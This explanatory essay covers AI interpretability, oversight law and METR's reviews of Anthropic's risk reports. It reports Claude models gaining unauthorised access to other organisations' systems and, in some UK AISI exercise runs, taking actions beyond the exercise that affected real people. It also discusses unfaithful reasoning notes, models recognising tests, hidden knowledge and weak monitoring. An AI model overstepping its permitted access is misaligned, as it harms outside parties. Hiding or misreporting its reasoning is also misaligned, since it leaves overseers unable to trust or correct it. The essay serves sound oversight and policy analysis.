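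### What models write about their own reasoning

Many frontier models write working notes before they answer, but Young's experiment with planted hints found that these notes often leave out what changed the answer. If the notes were faithful, they would be a much easier source of explanations.

Researchers can check a model's account of its reasoning by tracing its internal workings. In 2025, Anthropic researchers examined how a Claude model added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. The model correctly answered 95, but when the researchers asked how it had reached that answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1, instead of the process it had used.

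If a model's working notes contain a plan to cheat, its developer still has good reason to investigate. Notes without such a plan are much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. Outside assessors also need the notes, because the models' final answers in Young's experiment revealed much less. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access to internal models and their raw reasoning.

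### What the laws require

| Law | When it applies | Main duties | Duty to explain outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Since August 2025 | Documentation and, for the most capable models, evaluation, risk reduction and incident reports | None |
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Published safety framework, risk assessments and incident reports | None |
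| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Published safety framework and incident reports | None |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From January 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | Apparently none |

The EU's rules come closest to requiring an explanation of how a model works inside. They are separate from the Act's rules on high-risk systems and apply to the model itself, whatever a customer uses it for. A provider's technical documentation must cover the main design choices, what the model is designed to optimise for, and "the relevance of the different parameters, as applicable". Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and a frontier model has billions of them. Lawmakers probably wanted only a general account of their relevance, since the phrase appears in a list of design information and "as applicable" leaves room for such an account. Read literally,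 though, the phrase could require an explanation that no developer can give.

The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. Providers of models with this risk must also evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour. If interpretability tools became a normal part of such evaluations, the European Commission could argue that the Act already requires providers to use them.

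Companies can follow the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply. Under its safety and security chapter, a company assesses a model's risks, decides whether they are acceptable and sends the Commission a report justifying its decision. It must usually also have independent evaluators test the model. The chapter mentions techniques for making a model's written reasoning more transparent as an example of an emerging safeguard, but does not require them. Each report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. These can help a reader understand the test, but five faultless samples would rule out only fault rates above about 45%.

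SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise their assessment of catastrophic risks and disclose the extent of any outside evaluators' involvement, though they do not have to use outside evaluators. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer can therefore say nothing about how well it understands its model, but it needs good grounds to claim that it understands the model well enough to rule out a catastrophe.

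The RAISE Act is similar to California's law but requires large developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours rather than 15 days. Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor could find that a company had fully followed its safety framework without learning why its model behaves as it does.

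These state laws rely heavily on frameworks that the companies write themselves. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a complaint from the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic added a weaker "frontier compliance framework" to its main safety policy, with no binding provisions on the models it uses internally. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. It is also a predictable result of laws that penalise companies for breaking their promises but let them choose what to promise.

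### Why high coverage may not limit the risk

Suppose a developer can reliably explain some of a model's outputs, checks n of those at random, and finds no faults. A fault could be a wrong answer or a reason the developer would not accept. If the true fault rate among explained outputs is p, the chance of finding no faults is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn). That chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so the developer can be about 95% confident that p is no higher than 3/n.

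The checks provide no information about the residual outputs, and all of them could be faulty. The limit for the model as a whole is therefore:

overall fault rate ≤ c × 3/n + (1 − c)

With 90% coverage and 3,000 clean checks, this gives 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1, or about 10.1%, almost all of it from the outputs nobody can explain.

| Coverage | Clean checks of explained outputs | Clean checks of residual outputs | Limit on overall fault rate |
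|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3,000 | 0 | 10.1% |
| 90% | 3,000,000 | 0 | 10.0% |
| 99% | 3,000 | 0 | 1.1% |
| 90% | 3,000 | 300 | 0.23% |

Checking a thousand times as many explained outputs barely helps, but checking 300 residual outputs lowers the limit to about a fortieth of what it was. (The last row uses 3.7 instead of 3 because it combines two estimates, either of which could be wrong.)

It is unlikely that every residual output is faulty, and a developer will usually have some reason to think so. But the developer needs evidence about the residual outputs in particular, because they may well be worse than the rest if the model is hardest to explain in unusual situations.

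The developer could also check 3,000 outputs drawn at random from everything the model does. If none had a fault, the upper limit on the fault rate would be 0.1%, even if nobody could explain any of them. This works only if the checkers can recognise a fault without an explanation. They can run a piece of code to see whether it works, but they might miss a flaw the model had hidden in it. Explanations are most valuable for hidden faults like this, which sampling unexplained outputs is least likely to find.

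Problems can go unnoticed in evidence that nobody has examined, as a search of Anthropic's records shows. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company searched about 141,000 records of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The search had missed a set of records, and Anthropic found a fourth incident when it examined them in August.

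Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. An initial filter flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those more closely and found no further incidents as serious. Only the filter checked the other 472 million records. Reviewing a random sample of them would show how much it was likely to have missed.

Even a good random sample has limits when the harm is rare and severe. A fault rate of 0.1% allows 10,000 faults in ten million tasks, and a developer would need three million checks without a fault to lower the upper bound on that rate to one in a million. The tests also have to resemble real use, much as results on simple DNA mixtures do not validate software for complicated ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives two reasons why they may not: models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and some harmful behaviour may appear only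 in particular contexts.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In that report Anthropic argued that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The argument draws on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training and tests of the current models' behaviour, and doesn't depend on explaining any particular share of outputs. Anthropic had previously rated the risk "very low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

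In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but for a different reason. They relied mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or its success in training the models to behave well. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

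Arguing that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited is reasonable, since a model that can't carry out a catastrophic plan is safe whether or not anyone understands it. But this argument gets weaker as models become more capable. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had relied on it in part a year earlier.

Supervising such a model also requires someone to measure what it can do. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5, one of the main models in the August report, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought the model was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because of other information from Anthropic. A supervisor in METR's position therefore has neither a reliable explanation of the model nor a firm limit on what it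 can do.

The October review was fairly light. It drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR had much more access for *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examined the report's section on automated AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

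Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind that conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason, that the information could help competitors move faster, is plausible. It resembles Dun & Bradstreet's trade-secret defence, but METR, unlike a court, had no authority to decide what Anthropic should disclose.

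Outside review can improve a developer's argument even without that power. METR (2026) found that part of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected the company to revise the public version.

### Whether the law should require explanations

Amodei has argued that developers need to understand how AI works internally before it becomes overwhelmingly powerful, and that the present lack of understanding is essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. The best practical argument for his view is that tests can be misleading about what is inside a model.

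*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines models that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous cybersecurity knowledge. The models did badly on tests of that knowledge, as intended, but most of the training methods seemed to have hidden the knowledge instead of removing it. Examining the models' neurons helped show how it was hidden. A regulator that relied on the test scores would have thought those models safer than they were. In other experiments, examining neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into models.

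The law should not necessarily set a minimum coverage for explanations. A rule that counted explained neurons would measure the wrong thing, and one that counted explained outputs would reward developers for explaining easy ones. Developers could also meet either rule with a method that finds plausible explanations even in random networks. Amodei himself has argued that interpretability is too immature for governments to require it, since it isn't clear what companies should have to do.

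Testing has the advantage that governments and outside assessors can do it now. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported on a cybersecurity exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The testers did not need to understand the model's neurons to see that this was unacceptable. They had left internet access on and were using a version without the usual cybersecurity safeguards, so this rate doesn't apply to ordinary use.

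Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, worries that enthusiasm for audits has outpaced the science. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra points out that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on them. An auditor can confirm that a company ran the tests it promised without knowing whether those tests measure the risk.

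Her objection applies at least as much to mandatory explanations, which also lack an agreed test. It is a good reason to make companies publish more of their evidence. If a developer cites interpretability research as a reason to trust its model, regulators could require it to report how it chose the outputs it explained, how it checked the explanations, and how the model performed on a random sample of its other outputs. This would take far less work than explaining every output and would be more informative than a coverage figure.

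Limits on use can protect people while the evidence remains poor. A developer could stop a model from making large payments or deleting records unless a person approves. Such a limit makes the model less useful, and the person may approve whatever the model proposes, but the limit does not depend on anyone explaining the model correctly. The UK institute has since stopped leaving internet access on by default in its cybersecurity tests.
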